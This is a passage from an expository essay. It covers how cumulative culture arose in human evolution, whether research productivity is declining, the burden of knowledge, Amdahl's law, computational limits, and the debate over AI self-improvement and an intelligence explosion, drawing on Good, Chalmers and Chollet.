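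Most simulated species went on learning mainly by themselves. A few came to depend almost entirely on social learning and accumulated more than an individual could plausibly discover alone. Muthukrishna and colleagues identified four conditions that made this likelier:

- Learners copy very accurately. In simulations that began without social learning, they had to pick up nearly everything that the people they copied knew.
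- Individuals are already good at finding things out for themselves, but not so good that copying is pointless.
- Knowledge pays well, so that a little of it brings enough food or safety to support a costly brain.
- Knowledgeable individuals have slightly more offspring than others. If a few individuals have most of the offspring, the population loses the variation that social learning needs to get started, and it often dies out.

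The second condition shows how a species might cross the valley. Clever individuals discover more, which gives social learners something to copy. In Boyd and Richerson's formula, this is like raising δ from 0.001 to 0.1. When the researchers instead started with only social learners, individual learners soon took over because nobody knew anything worth copying. Social learning returned only after they had made enough discoveries.

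*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* also compares the simulated species with real primates, with mixed results. Among simulated species that relied mainly on social learning, brain size and group size had a correlation of 0.72, not far from the 0.48 to 0.61 found in primates. But the correlation between brain size and the length of the juvenile period was only 0.17, compared with 0.61 in primates, although the two studies measured that period differently.

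More seriously, the researchers fixed the accuracy of copying in each simulation, so the model can't explain how accurate copying evolved. They suspect that accuracy would have risen if allowed to evolve. A separate simulation, in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, also needed some individual and social learning from the start.

### A way of life that brought learners closer together

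In *The origins of human cumulative culture*, Migliano and Vinicius argue that the way early humans found food changed their social life, which made social learning more useful. From around two million years ago, our ancestors ranged over larger areas of savannah and ate more meat and roots. Migliano and Vinicius think this gradually led to the way hunter-gatherers live today, with couples who divide the work, weak hierarchies, shared food and frequent moves between camps.

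Social tolerance and food sharing could each make learning easier. Chimpanzees often can't sit close to a skilled adult for long, because dominant animals don't tolerate it. They learn to soak up water with moss, for example, by reusing discarded sponges. Hunter-gatherer children can watch adults from many families at close range. Adults also have more reason to teach when they share the catch, since a better hunter brings in food for everyone. Among the Agta of the Philippines, adults teach young people to catch octopus while hunting with them.

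Moving between camps exposes people to more techniques than any one group has. In the societies that Migliano and Vinicius discuss, families move every 16 days on average. A group can also know far more than any of its members. One BaYaka population in the Congo used 32 medicinal plants, but nobody knew them all.

In Boyd and Richerson's formula, this way of life lets learners observe more people and makes it easier to learn from them. It may also have evolved because it helped people get food, so it could have been worthwhile before cumulative culture existed. But most of the evidence comes from people living today, who have inherited a rich culture, so camps linked by marriage and friendship could be a result of cumulative culture as well as a cause. Migliano and Vinicius acknowledge that nobody can reconstruct step by step how this way of life evolved.

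### Learning how to learn from others

Birch and Heyes (2020), in *The Cultural Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, give genes a smaller role. They accept that genetic evolution gave humans larger brains, longer childhoods, better working memory and more self-control. But these traits help with almost any task, including finding food in a changing climate. Birch and Heyes propose that culture gave people their special abilities for learning from each other, such as imitation. They call this the self-assembly hypothesis and the resulting abilities "cognitive gadgets".

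Their starting platform is the simple social learning that many animals have. An animal can learn by watching others that a place is dangerous or that digging there turns up food. It also pays more attention to some companions than others, especially if it has been rewarded near them before. From there, Birch and Heyes describe five steps:

1. Children learn useful skills, mostly from their parents. Parents with better skills have more surviving children, who learn the same skills, so these slowly spread.
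2. Children also learn whom to watch by following their parents' gaze. Good habits of attention spread in the same slow way.
3. People become able to think about explicit rules, such as learning stone-working from whoever makes the most symmetrical tools. Parents pass these rules on to their children.
4. The rules lead learners to the best toolmakers in a large group. A small improvement can now spread by attracting learners, without having to give anyone more children.
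5. The abilities used in learning improve too. Groups whose members imitate well do better and attract newcomers, whose children grow up learning to imitate well.

Wild dolphins in Shark Bay, Australia, may be at the first step. Some protect their beaks with sponges while they search the sea floor for food. Daughters learn this from their mothers, and there is some evidence that mothers who do it have more offspring. Birch and Heyes suggest that the third step began about 700,000 years ago and took hundreds of thousands of years.

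This would make the valley much shallower. If general abilities already help people find food enough to outweigh their drawbacks, using them for social learning adds only a small fitness loss K. The early steps also don't need skills too hard for one individual to discover.

The fifth step is the least convincing. Parents looking for a new group can see whether its members are healthy much more easily than they can see how well they imitate. Health also depends on water, disease and luck, so choosing healthy groups would favour better imitation only weakly. Birch and Heyes say the hypothesis deserves testing but don't claim to have shown that events happened this way.

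### How to tell genetic from cultural origins

If genes specify imitation in detail, babies should be able to imitate with very little experience, whereas if children learn to imitate, the ability should depend on their experience. A famous 1970s study seemed to show that newborns copy facial expressions, but Birch and Heyes cite a later, larger study that found no sign that they do. They also cite evidence that imitation develops slowly and depends on experiences such as looking in mirrors and being imitated by adults, which let a child connect how a movement feels with how it looks.

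Understanding other people's thoughts is a harder case. Many researchers came to think this ability was genetically specified because it relies on particular areas of the brain and autistic people often find it difficult. But reading, which everyone has to learn, also relies on specialised brain areas and has its own developmental disorder, dyslexia, so neither fact shows that an ability is innate. Birch and Heyes point out that children's understanding of minds also depends on how much adults talk to them about thoughts and feelings. They consider the evidence on language less clear.

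An ability that needs experience can still have a large genetic contribution. Babies seem to be born with a tendency to look at faces and listen to voices, which may help them learn from people. Brain scans can't easily separate the effects of genes from those of learning. Key describes research by Hecht and colleagues in which people practised making stone hand-axes. Those with certain stronger connections in the brain made better tools, the sort of difference natural selection could act on. But practice changed the connections between brain regions, so some differences could result from learning.

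A more direct test would check whether genes that affect social learning spread at the same time as new tools. Key says a lack of ancient DNA from the Stone Age makes this almost impossible at present. Research on animals may be more practical. Vervet monkeys, for example, pay more attention to females than to males when they learn to open a box of food. Nobody knows whether each monkey finds out for itself that females are worth watching or learns it by seeing whom adults watch. If young monkeys learn it from adults, the second step of the self-assembly hypothesis doesn't require anything uniquely human.

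Even if children today learn to imitate mostly through culture, their ancestors may have learned in another way. A habit can begin as culture and later gain a genetic basis, as the link between herding and digesting milk suggests. Children therefore provide better evidence of how people acquire these abilities now than of how the abilities began.

### Tools that one person could invent

The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi 3 in Kenya, date to about 3.3 million years ago. Their makers struck large, sharp-edged flakes from blocks of stone, although *Searching for the earliest archaeological record* notes that the evidence is still debated. Oldowan tools are better documented. Their makers held a stone in one hand and struck sharp flakes off it with a second stone. The earliest known Oldowan site, Nyayanga in Kenya, is about 2.9 million years old.

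The first tools were probably older than any archaeologists have found. Key uses the dates of known sites to estimate that flake-making began about 3.9 million years ago, though the method is less precise than that figure suggests. Before then, human ancestors may have used naturally sharp stones.

Human ancestors could also have made sharp flakes by accident. In *Flake production*, Proffitt, de Sousa Medeiros and colleagues (2025) found that capuchin monkeys in Brazil do this when they crack nuts with stones. The flakes resemble those of early toolmakers. An ancestor who cracked nuts this way would only have needed to notice that a broken piece could cut.

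Many archaeologists have taken Oldowan tools as evidence of humanlike teaching or imitation, because people learn to make them faster with help. Claudio Tennie and his colleagues object that faster learning shows only that help is useful. To find out whether help is necessary, researchers need to see whether people can make the tools without it.

In *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*, Snyder, Reeves and Tennie (2022) gave 28 people a box with a reward inside and a rope holding the door shut. Each person worked alone for up to four hours, without being told to make a tool. They had a granite block, a river cobble and a half-sphere of glass, which breaks much like flint.

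All 25 participants who had never seen anyone make stone tools tried techniques that early toolmakers used, and 22 of them made a cutting tool and used it without prompting. Most had seen finished stone tools, perhaps in a museum. But two said they knew nothing about stone tools, and both made a usable one in less than 25 minutes.

This is strong evidence that an Oldowan flake doesn't prove its maker learned from somebody else. But it doesn't show that early toolmakers could make flakes without learning from others, because the participants had modern brains and had used knives all their lives. Chimpanzees do much worse, and according to *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools*, they don't pick up the skill from others either. The earliest toolmakers were probably somewhere between chimpanzees and modern people in ability, but we can't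 test them directly.

*A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines the dates of Oldowan sites in Africa and finds no gap long enough to suggest that people had lost the skill of making stone tools. Each generation may have learned it from the last. But if individuals could easily reinvent flake-making, there would be no long gaps even when groups often forgot it.

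### When tools became too complicated for one inventor

Paige and Perreault (2024) counted the steps needed to make stone tools from different periods to find out when toolmakers began to rely on cumulative culture. They compared these counts with what individuals can manage without inherited techniques, based on tools made by other primates, stones flaked at random and the efforts of people with no experience of making stone tools. The results suggest that cumulative culture began in the Middle Pleistocene.

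Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the results:

| Period | Steps needed to make the tools | Compared with the baseline |
|--|--|--|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 1 to 6 | Within it |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 | Mostly within it, sometimes slightly above |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 | Often far above it |

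The middle period includes the first hand-axes, from about 1.75 million years ago. They look much more sophisticated than Oldowan flakes, and people today need a lot of practice to make good ones. But counting the steps in making a tool doesn't measure how difficult each step is. Someone who strikes in the right order may still ruin the stone by hitting it at the wrong angle.

It is therefore safer to say that cumulative culture began by 600,000 years ago than that it began then. Because the baseline includes modern people, it may also be too high for ancestors with smaller brains, who could have needed help with simpler tools. Wooden tools have mostly rotted away, and a group could build up detailed knowledge of plants or animal tracks without leaving any trace. Key's review lists some possible earlier signs, including regular production of bone tools by 1.5 million years ago. About 900,000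 years ago, toolmakers in South Africa were shaping stone blocks so that they could strike off large flakes of a planned form.

Other evidence also points to the period around and after 600,000 years ago. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* emphasises tools with several parts, such as stone-tipped spears. Making one required preparing a point, a shaft and often an adhesive, then joining them. The adhesive is especially hard to learn about from the finished spear.

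Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, assessed how people would have had to pass on 103 Stone Age practices. They concluded that people could explain things openly, perhaps with both gestures and words, by at least 600,000 years ago, and that the crucial period for modern language was between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. These conclusions rest on modern archaeologists' judgements of how hard ancient skills were to learn, and Colagè and d'Errico acknowledge that their own experience may affect those judgements. At Jaljulia in Israel, researchers have found hand-axes from which the makers also struck a flake of a chosen shape. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* describes these as possible evidence of cumulative culture by the end of the Lower Palaeolithic, the earliest part of the Stone Age.

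These dates are hard to reconcile with the idea that cumulative culture drove the growth of the human brain. *Homo erectus* already had a larger brain than earlier species nearly two million years ago, more than a million years before tools clearly passed the baseline. Cumulative culture may have started much earlier than the stone tools show. Or something else may have caused the early growth, and cumulative culture the later growth. The second explanation would fit the simulations, in which clever individual learners usually have to come before cumulative culture.

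Even tools that individuals could invent for themselves may have helped. Cutting and pounding food makes it easier to chew, and meat provides more energy than tough plants. Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed that a better diet allowed *Homo erectus* to have a smaller gut, which freed energy for a larger brain. On this account, long before culture became cumulative, simple tools could have helped people evolve the intelligence to make better ones.

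Key warns that it is often impossible to tell which change came first. For example, a small projection on a bone in the palm steadies the bone when someone grips a large tool. The earliest known example is 1.42 million years old. Hand-axes are older, but very few hand bones survive from that time. The projection may have made hand-axes practical, or it may have evolved because people were already using them.

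### Where the mind's "native strength" came from

Spinoza left open where the mind's native strength came from, and research on human evolution partly explains it. His claim about physical tools holds up well, since a monkey can produce a sharp edge by accident and a person can learn to make one on purpose in half an hour. Early tools probably changed what people ate and how their hands and brains evolved, so later toolmakers started with more native ability than earlier ones.

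If Birch and Heyes are right, some of the abilities that seem most natural to us are not native in Spinoza's sense, because other people helped to produce them. A child who imitates a toolmaker would be using an ability that her parents helped her develop by copying her expressions and talking to her about what people think, although neither she nor they would have thought of it as a tool.

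## What slows or stops the growth

Researchers today inherit better tools than anyone before them. Yet by some measures each one achieves less than a researcher did fifty years ago, and progress in several fields has kept roughly its old pace only because many more people work on it.

### Whether ideas get harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, started from a simple equation:

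growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. Its best-known example is the computer chip. Since the early 1970s, manufacturers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, or roughly 35 per cent growth a year. Between 1971 and 2014 the research effort behind this growth rose 18-fold, so each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much growth at the end as at the start. Even the narrowest count of relevant spending gives an eightfold rise in research effort.

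They found declines in other fields too. For medicine, they measured progress by the years of life saved as death rates fell, and research effort by the number of published clinical trials.

| | Years | Research effort rose by a factor of | Research productivity fell by a factor of |
|--|--|--|--|
| Transistors on a chip | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 |
| Corn yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 |
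| Wheat yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 6.1 | 11.7 |
| Cotton yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 10.6 | 3.8 |
| Cancer | 1975–2006 | 14.1 | 4.8 |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24.2 | 25.3 |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 |

The usual explanation is that people make the easy improvements first. Chip designers also had better computers every year, and the result already includes any help these gave them. So the tools may well have made designers more capable, but not enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work.

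Research productivity hasn't always declined. Bloom and colleagues found that it rose in cotton when they counted research on pests and weeds. In cancer research, it rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then fell. In 1985, more than eight years of life were saved per 100,000 people for each published cancer trial. By 2006, the figure was just over one.

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) object that the result for chips depends on what counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that an idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold, because chips were gaining transistors over a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit, and that they were asking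 whether steady percentage growth takes more and more research, as it clearly does for chips.

The two calculations are compatible. Research productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year while the number of transistors on a chip grew by 35 per cent, so a fixed number of researchers would add transistors at a rate proportional to the existing number raised to the power of about 0.8. This power is the returns exponent, *r*. Each researcher adds more transistors a year than before because *r* is above 0, but those transistors are a smaller percentage of the total because *r* is below 1.

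The figures for medicine and the whole economy are weaker. Durvasula, Eyuboglu and Ritzwoller (2024), in *Counting Clinical Trials*, used language models to classify medical abstracts and found that the number of published trials had been stable since 2010. Bloom and colleagues' keyword search had shown a steep rise, partly because it also picked up reviews of earlier trials. The new count begins after the cancer figures end, but those figures rest on the same kind of search. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues used total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and capital don't explain. Guzey and colleagues point out that this measure fell by about 2 per cent in the United States between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000.

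Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, counted patents instead of inferring ideas from growth. Across all US firms, patents per dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017, and so did the patents that later inventors built on most. In the early years, a firm that spent 10 per cent more on research later got about 2.6 per cent more patents. By the end, it got 4.8 per cent more. They conclude that firms still find ideas but other things now hold back growth. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives the example of farmers who don't buy improved seed, whose yields would stagnate however good the plant breeders were.

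This is a serious objection to the economy-wide figure, and perhaps to the one for crops. It is weaker against the figure for chips, which measures what manufacturers could build rather than what customers bought. Patents also record that somebody had an idea, but not how much the idea added to anyone's ability. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that many ideas are never patented.

*Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* argues that people also get better at finding ideas, so the rate of progress depends on whether they improve faster than the problems get harder. It argues that they generally have, because growth has sped up over the long run. But part of that improvement came from having more people, and better tools may not make up the difference if the number of researchers stops growing.

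### The burden of knowledge

Research may also get harder because researchers have more to learn before they can start. An inventor can buy a microscope in an afternoon but needs years to learn what other people have discovered with one. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones who studied chips) calls this the burden of knowledge.

Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, looked for signs of this in US patents:

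- Inventors got their first patent later, by about 0.66 years per decade.
- The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 in 1999.
- Inventors working alone became about 6 per cent less likely per decade to switch fields between one patent and the next.

Jones could find ages for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and those he found weren't a random sample. Each trend could also have another cause. Cheap telephone calls, for instance, may have made it easier to work in teams. But Jones argues that it is hard to explain the trends by separate causes when they occur together. If there were no more to learn than before, people who studied for longer should know more fields, not fewer.

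In his model, the amount someone has to learn is the breadth of their expertise multiplied by the depth of the field. Suppose a field contains 1,000 facts and each inventor has time to learn 500. Two inventors can cover it between them. If the field grows to 4,000 facts and longer study lets each inventor learn 800, covering it takes five inventors.

Inventing the microprocessor took such a team. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn it into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin, who did.

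Inventors seem to deal with deeper fields mainly by specialising. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, against 1.41 for amusement devices, yet the average age at first patent was about 29 in 31 of 36 categories. Specialists can fill gaps in each other's knowledge, but they have to explain their work to one another, and they may miss a connection between two fields if no one person knows both.

A later start also shortens careers. In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones (2010) found that leading innovators did not make up for the lost years by being more productive after early middle age. The average age at which Nobel prizewinners and great inventors did their noted work rose by six years over the twentieth century, according to the blog Marginal Revolution (2011).

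The best reply is that people don't have to learn everything their predecessors learned. James Clerk Maxwell set out his theory of electromagnetism in 1865 in twenty equations. About twenty years later, Oliver Heaviside reduced the core of it to four by using a new notation for vectors, which are quantities with a direction. Students still have to learn the notation, but they can reuse it to study fluids and forces. New theories can also make old knowledge unnecessary. Chemists, for example, no longer have to learn the theory that burning wood releases phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist.

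Jones accepts that a scientific revolution could simplify what people need to know, and that better teaching could help them learn it faster, though he suspects the brain limits how fast. His patent data suggest that neither kept up with the growth of knowledge between 1975 and 1999. That period is short in the history of notation, so the data are weak evidence about whether the amount people need to learn must always grow.

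### When one part of the work stays slow

Even a researcher who has learned everything necessary may have to wait for an experiment. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a calculation that they can share. The same reasoning applies to any kind of work. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a tool makes a share *p* of it *s* times faster. That share now takes *p*/*s*, and the rest still takes 1 − *p*. The whole job becomes faster by a factor of

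1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

By Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a job can only speed up the whole job so far, because the other parts still take as long as before. Suppose an engineer spends eight weeks calculating the shape of an engine part and two weeks waiting for a foundry to cast it. If a computer makes the calculations ten times faster, they take 0.8 weeks and the whole job takes 2.8, so it is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the calculations took no time, the engineer would still wait two weeks, and the job would be only five times faster.

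| Share of the work that speeds up | 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Without limit |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

The part that doesn't speed up is the bottleneck, and it becomes more important as everything else improves. Waiting took up a fifth of the engineer's time at first, but 71 per cent once the calculations were ten times faster.

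Experiments and materials often limit growth because they depend on physical processes that don't go faster when people think faster. A breeder who crosses two kinds of wheat has to wait for the plants to grow. A doctor who wants to know how many patients survive for five years has to wait five years. Researchers also often have to run experiments one after another, because they need the result of one to choose the next.

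Hiring more researchers may not help either. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* raises this question about growth in general. If Fort and colleagues are right that the problem lies outside research, adding researchers would speed up a part of the process that isn't the bottleneck.

But thinkers can look for ways round a bottleneck. Yudkowsky contrasts them with uranium in a reactor, which doesn't push out the rod that is slowing the reaction. In the 1940s, the plant breeder Norman Borlaug grew wheat in two parts of Mexico with different seasons to raise two generations a year instead of one. The engineer could similarly test designs in a simulation and send only the best one to the foundry. If that cut the wait from two weeks to one, the greatest possible speed-up would rise from five times to ten.

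Researchers can also run many experiments at once if none depends on another's result, or use the time saved on calculation to choose experiments more carefully and so need fewer. Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same, but people with better tools often find a different way to do it. Some waiting usually still remains. Borlaug's plants took months to grow, and a simulation is reliable only if somebody has checked it against real castings.

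### Telling an improvement from a change

Anyone who wants to improve a tool has to know whether a new version is better. This is easy when the difference is large, but chance can hide a small difference.

Suppose a bow-maker tries a new glue. Her shots vary in distance, with a standard deviation (a measure of their typical spread) of 10 metres. She wants the true difference between the old and new bows to be at least twice the standard error, which measures how much the difference between their averages varies by chance. The number of shots she needs with each bow is

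*n* = 8σ² / *d*²,

where σ is the spread and *d* is the true difference. If the new glue adds 10 metres, she needs eight shots with each bow. If it adds one metre, she needs 800, and even then she has only about an even chance of seeing a difference that large.

Halving the size of an improvement makes it four times as much work to detect. Once a field has used up its large improvements, it must test small ones, so new ideas become harder to test as well as harder to find. Mistakes can also accumulate. If the bow-maker tries a hundred useless changes, two or three will probably pass her test by luck, and she may build later bows around them.

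A test can also measure the wrong thing. The Turkish pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot solved more problems while they had it, but then did worse in the exam. Progress is also hard to measure across whole societies. Economists have decades of data on research but still disagree about whether it has become less productive.

Better measurement can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. If the bow-maker clamps the bow to a stand and halves the spread of her shots, she needs a quarter as many. For some problems, checking an answer is far easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check 83 and 97 by multiplying them. In such cases people can safely use an answer from a tool that is much better at the problem than they are. A proposed school curriculum or economic policy is harder to check, because its effects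 may take decades to appear and are difficult to separate from those of other causes.

### What no tool can compute

Some limits on checking apply to every possible tool. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose somebody has a checker that always predicts this correctly.
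2. They use it to write a contrary program. Given the text of any program, the contrary program asks the checker what that program would do with its own text, and then does the opposite.
3. They give the contrary program its own text.
4. If the checker predicts that it will stop, it runs for ever. If the checker predicts that it will run for ever, it stops.
5. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

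Problems like this are called undecidable. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to almost every question about what a program computes. For example, no general method can determine whether a new version of a program always gives the same answers as the old one. If human thinking is a kind of computation, people can't have such a method either.

This is a limited obstacle because nobody needs to check every possible program. Programmers can write theirs in a form that is easier to verify. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues, for example, built a compiler with a computer-checked proof that its translations preserve the original program's behavior.

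Other proven limits apply only to a particular way of working. In the experiment on sorting six pictures, there were 720 possible orders, and one comparison can at best halve the number that remain. Nine comparisons can distinguish only 512 orders, so any method that works by comparing pairs sometimes needs at least ten. But someone who finds numbers on the backs of the pictures doesn't need to compare them at all.

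Physical limits on computing rest on well-tested laws of nature rather than mathematical proof. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a large computer can't coordinate all its parts instantly. Manufacturers can't make a working transistor smaller than an atom. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Computers could in principle avoid some of that heat by erasing less, but any machine with finite energy and matter has a finite memory.

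Other supposed limits are only assumptions. In the problem known as 3-SAT, one has to make each of *n* statements true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the statements. There are 2ⁿ combinations, or about 10³⁰ for 100 statements. Computer scientists had found methods faster than trying every combination, but despite long effort, the running time of every known method still grew exponentially with *n*. Many came to assume that no method could avoid this, an assumption called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and used it to argue that other problems were hard too.

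An AI system at OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, The New York Times (2026) reported in "How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science". Lance Fortnow (October 2026) reports in "The Exponential Time Refutation" that the refutation came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic (October 2026) published a separate refutation in "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT", and its model Claude found the central method. Results that relied on the hypothesis have lost that support, although some of the problems may still be hard. The refutation doesn't mean that every large 3-SAT problem is now quick to solve, and it doesn't settle whether P equals NP, the question of whether every problem with quickly checkable answers also has a quick method for finding them.

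The case matters for bootstrapping because it weakens the argument for an "intelligence fizzle", which Yudkowsky set out without endorsing. The hypothesis seemed to support that argument for a large family of problems, but it no longer does. Decades of failure to find a better method were evidence about the people and tools involved in the search, but did not prove that none existed.

### Which limits are ceilings

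If ideas get harder to find without running out, growth slows but need not stop. With an *r* of 0.8, a fixed number of researchers would keep improving chips forever if physics allowed it, though at a falling percentage rate. But a single method of improvement can reach a limit. Transistors cannot shrink past the size of an atom, and people will then have to find another way to compute.

The burden of knowledge would stop growth only if nobody could master even a narrow specialty in a working life. At the rate Jones measured, the average age at which inventors get their first patent would take more than five hundred years to rise from 29 to 65. A trend from the late twentieth century can't be assumed to last that long, but it suggests that this limit is approaching slowly.

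A bottleneck limits how much a given set of tools can speed up a job, but it doesn't limit ability, because a team that works only five times faster can still keep learning and inventing. Poor judgement is more dangerous, since people who can't recognise improvements may stop making progress or get worse without noticing. They can often start improving again by finding a better test, but they first have to realise they need one.

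Undecidability permanently rules out certain universal tools, but people can still solve endlessly many particular problems. Finite energy and matter are the clearest limit on total computing power. That limit doesn't determine how much anyone could achieve with the power available, because a better method can solve the same problem with far less computation.

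## AI systems that build tools and help build their successors

Engineers use programs to design chips and to check other programs, but for most of the history of computing people decided what to try next. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good considered what would happen if a machine could make those decisions too.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

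1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

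The argument has a small gap before its fourth step, because a machine that designs better than people might still be unable to design anything better than itself. Chalmers (2010) addresses this gap in *The Singularity*. If people designed the first machine, it can't be better than the best machine that people can design. A machine that designs better than people can exceed that limit, so it can design something more intelligent than itself.

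Chalmers then rebuilds the argument with three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" is more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse.

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

Each premise includes the condition that no obstacle, such as a war or a decision to stop, gets in the way. Chalmers uses "soon" to mean within decades.

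The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Engineers can usually improve a program or a learning method and get a better result. But if they made AI by copying a human brain neuron by neuron, a more exact copy would be no cleverer than the original.

The third premise depends on design ability growing in proportion to intelligence. Chalmers calls this condition, which Yudkowsky quoted, a proportionality thesis. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains start at 10 per cent and halve each time, as with a feedback factor of 0.5, intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above where it began.

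Chalmers thinks diminishing returns like these are perhaps the most serious obstacle within the design process. He answers that small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. His example is Turing, who gave us the computer, when an average person would have designed nothing important. But Turing had also studied mathematics that most people never learn, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of his ability from that of his education.

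Chalmers also gives a version of the argument for an intelligence explosion that relies on one ability that helps to increase itself, such as programming, and other abilities that rise with it, rather than on a single measure of intelligence. Programming might then improve enormously while the ability to settle political disputes hardly changes. This version fits the present evidence better, because programming is among the things AI systems do best. Chalmers thought that if anything prevented an explosion, it would most likely be a choice by people or machines not to build the next system.

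### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, the engineer who created the neural-network software Keras, rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky quotes much of the essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his research institute, MIRI.

Chollet argued that a brain is only one part of what solves problems, and that most human intelligence is in books, tools, institutions and other people. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would have grown up without writing and met few intellectual challenges. Even today, people with exceptional IQs don't gain exceptional control over the world. Nobody could build a machine more intelligent than themselves alone, he argued, and if humanity ever builds one, it will have taken billions of people and thousands of years. He expected such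 a machine to add to civilisation's shared resources, as people do, but thought it couldn't outpace them.

Much of what we know about cultural evolution supports his starting point. Yudkowsky mainly disputes what follows from it. He argues that human brains are all very similar, so we can infer little from the small differences between people about what a very different mind could do. Even the cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but it would have been a mistake to infer that no primate ever would.

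He also points to Go, where human players built up their knowledge over many generations and passed it on through teachers and records. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero started from the rules and, by playing against itself, learned in three days to play better than any of them. People also don't combine their abilities very efficiently. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands who discussed every move online. Yudkowsky suspects that speech is too slow to join many brains into one good player, whereas a machine could exchange information with its own tools very quickly.

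AlphaGo Zero refutes the idea that no single system can outdo a civilisation's stored knowledge. But Go has the unusual advantage that its rules determine who won, so the program could play millions of games and get a perfectly reliable result from each with very little time or computing power. To test a new way of training AI, researchers have to train something with it, which can take weeks and a great many chips. AlphaGo Zero is therefore weaker evidence that an AI could improve AI in the same way.

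In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, Chollet accepts that self-improvement is real but says it typically doesn't explode, because speeding up one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. Vinding adds in *When Machines Improve Machines* that engineers already depend on programs for calculations no person could do. Superhuman abilities have therefore been helping to make better machines for some time, and the result has been steady growth. One could reply that people still had to do everything the programs couldn't, and that the pace might change once no step has to wait for a person.

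In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make an argument similar to Chollet's. They think earlier leaps in intelligence, such as language and writing, came from new ways of joining minds together rather than from better individual brains, and they expect the next to come from billions of people working with an even larger number of AI systems. They also find a social process within single models: when developers reward a model only for correct answers, it begins to write out arguments between different points of view, and encouraging this makes its answers more accurate.

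Chollet may be right about the form that growth will take, but that doesn't imply growth will be slow. A million copies of an AI researcher that could instantly read each other's notes would also be a society. And today's AI models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they start with much of civilisation's knowledge. Chollet's objection is most convincing for shared resources that a machine can't copy, such as chip factories and the results of experiments nobody has run yet.

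### Programs that build up a library

Long before AI could do research, computer scientists built programs that made small resources for themselves. Kevin Ellis and colleagues described one of them, DreamCoder, in 2021. It solved puzzles by writing short programs, and it worked in repeating cycles:

- It searched for a program that solved each puzzle.
- It looked for pieces that kept recurring in its solutions and stored them in a library as single operations. A new piece earned its place if it made the library and the solutions shorter overall.
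- It trained a neural network to guess which operations would help with a given puzzle, using both the solved puzzles and new ones that it made up from the library.

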